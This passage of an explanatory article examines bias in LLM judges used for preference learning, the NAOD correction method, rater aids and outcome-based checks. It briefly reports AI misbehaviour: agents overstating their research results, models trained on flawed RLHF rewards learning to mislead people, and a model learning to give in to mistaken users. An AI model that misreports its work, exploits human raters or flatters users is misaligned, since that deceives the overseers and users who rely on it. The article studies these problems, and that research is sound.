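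All eight judges in the medical study favoured their own answers, which noise can't easily explain. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own too high if they were weak and too low if they were strong, and across eight judges these errors would cancel. However, Ansari and colleagues had no human rankings of the answers, so they can't say whether the model that wrote an answer or the other judges ranked it correctly. One possible cause is that a model has the same gaps in knowledge when it writes and when it judges. If it lacks information about a drug interaction, it will leave the interaction out of its answer and won't penalise the omission when judging.

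### How choosing informative pairs can expose bias

A judge can look accurate on average because its errors cancel. Suppose the quality gap is 0.5 in every pair, and the judge has a constant bias of 0.5 against longer answers. The better answer wins 50 percent of the time when it is longer and 73 percent when it is shorter. If each case makes up half the data, the better answer wins 62 percent of the time overall, almost exactly the rate for an unbiased judge.

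Suppose a developer chooses the pairs that the judge finds closest, and the longer answer is better in 80 percent of them. The average falls to 55 percent, and a reward model trained as if these verdicts were unbiased would learn a gap of 0.19 instead of 0.5. This happens because the developer has selected the pairs on which the same judge misses the difference.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in general. Let δ be the judge's preference probability minus the human one, and let *X* be the difference between the two answers' features. The judge's errors shift the learned reward in the direction given by the average of δ*X*. Calibrating the judge on ordinary data doesn't guarantee that this average is zero. Even if it is zero on that data, choosing which pairs to compare changes the mix of pairs and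 can make it non-zero.

Their correction estimates the judge's bias together with the human reward. It assumes that

judge's preference for A = σ(Xθ + Wa),

where θ is the human reward's weights, *W* describes features that the judge treats differently from people, such as length, and *a* is the strength of that difference. The information left about human preferences, once the bias has to be estimated too, is

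A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

*A* is the apparent information about the human reward, *D* is the information about the bias, and *C* measures how far the two overlap.

An example shows why the overlap matters. A developer buys 100 verdicts on pairs whose answers differ by one unit in quality and one unit in length, and each verdict has a close to 50 percent chance of favoring either answer.

| Share of pairs in which the better answer is longer | Apparent information | Information after allowing for bias |
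|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 0 |
| 80% | 25 | 16 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 |

In the top row, every verdict could reflect either quality or length, so the judge's labels can't separate the two. Du and colleagues' method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), chooses pairs that make it possible to distinguish their effects. It also gives more weight to uncertainties that would change the policy's answers, and adds a set of trusted human labels, which have no judge bias.

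The test used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and stored verdicts from 17 judges. Each method could use 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret measures how far the resulting policy falls short of one based on a larger set of earlier human choices.

| Selection method | Regret, in thousandths | Human choices predicted correctly |
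|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Most uncertain verdicts | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Same criterion as NAOD, without allowing for bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimality | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD had 29.1 percent lower regret than the matched method that ignored bias, and 18.9 percent lower regret than D-optimality. Choosing the most uncertain verdicts produced a worse policy than collecting no new labels. But NAOD was only 0.05 percentage points more accurate than random selection at predicting human choices. The features were reduced to two dimensions, which may limit how much any method could improve predictions.

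Researchers using NAOD also need to know what kind of bias to look for. Du and colleagues learned this from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which they did not count in the budgets. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels, the method that ignored bias did better than NAOD when there were few earlier comparisons. The two did about equally well with 960 earlier comparisons, and NAOD did better with 1,920.

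NAOD treats human choices as the truth. It can remove a judge's bias against long answers if people don't share that bias. But if people can't see that one diagnosis is wrong, NAOD will adjust an accurate judge to match their mistake.

### Stronger judges

A stronger judge adds information about fine distinctions if it has relevant knowledge that the raters lack. It is also cheap enough to use widely, since *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* estimates that model labels cost 100 to 1,000 times less than human ones. But if the policy is already among the best models available, its developer may have no stronger judge, and a judge of similar ability may miss the errors that the policy makes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two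 that lead its index of AI capabilities. A model that can't do a task to that standard may not recognise work that meets it. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, which reduce self-preference but can't reveal an error that every judge misses.

A judge can also lack information that the rater has. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two answers to their own past questions, only one of which drew on stored facts about them. On the 291 pairs that they marked as clearly different, a language model judge predicted their choice 59.6 percent of the time, even though it could read the same stored facts. Existing reward models averaged 58.8 percent. Always guessing the more common choice would have done about as well. A model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8 percent. General ability was therefore not enough to predict these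 choices, even though the people found the differences clear.

### Critiques and tools for raters

Help for raters adds information when it lets them check something they could not check before. Running a program, opening a cited source or seeing where a proof fails can lower *s*. Hwang and colleagues had experts flag irrelevant paragraphs and check whether the cited evidence supported five to eight central claims in each report. They concluded that testing individual measures of quality requires separate judgments like these, because an overall preference doesn't show what it was based on.

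Showing raters a suggested verdict is riskier. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave crowd workers a language model's suggestions during a deliberately ambiguous labelling task and found that the suggestions anchored their answers, though the researchers note that experts may be less susceptible.

Suppose raters would choose the better answer 62 percent of the time on their own, but 40 percent of them adopt a model's suggestion instead. The better answer then gets 77 percent of the votes when the suggestion is right and 37 percent when it is wrong. In the second case, hiring more raters only makes the wrong result look more certain. The votes also stop being independent, because many repeat one model's opinion. A critique that points to a specific error is safer than a suggestion if raters can verify the error, but a persuasive false critique would have the same effect as a wrong suggestion.

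### Outcomes that can be checked

For some tasks, a developer can measure the result instead of asking which answer looks better. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The evaluators measured how much each technique improved a model. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the gain from the human-made technique, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". A rater comparing the agents' reports would have had to judge those claims, but the measurement did not depend on them.

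Checking outcomes supplies new information and can reveal differences that no rater would notice. It may also reduce the incentive to persuade. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, wrong answers from models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had learned to exploit human weaknesses because the ordinary rewards were flawed.

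But an outcome test can miss differences between answers. Two programs may pass the same tests even though one is easier to maintain. Outcomes may also take years to learn, as with medical advice, and checking them can cost far more than a vote. In the experiment that Owen and Bye describe, the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

### Clear pairs of weaker answers

If raters can't compare the strongest answers, developers can pair weaker ones whose order is already clear, as in delta learning. This avoids the need for fine distinctions, but it also provides no information about them.

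Comparing weak answers may be enough when the same difference appears in both weak and strong answers. If a model learns from poor answers that correct arithmetic is better than incorrect arithmetic, the lesson should also apply to harder problems. But comparing weak answers doesn't help with differences that appear only among strong ones. For example, two weak medical answers may both miss the diagnosis, so the model learns nothing from comparing them about whether a correctly diagnosed patient needs urgent imaging.

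A wide quality gap between two answers protects the rater's verdict from bias, but a model trained on such pairs can still learn unwanted behavior. The model that Blank and colleagues studied, for example, also learned the larger model's tendency to give in to mistaken users. A developer who uses such pairs because raters can't judge the strongest answers may also have nobody who can notice when the trained model has learned the wrong difference between the answers.
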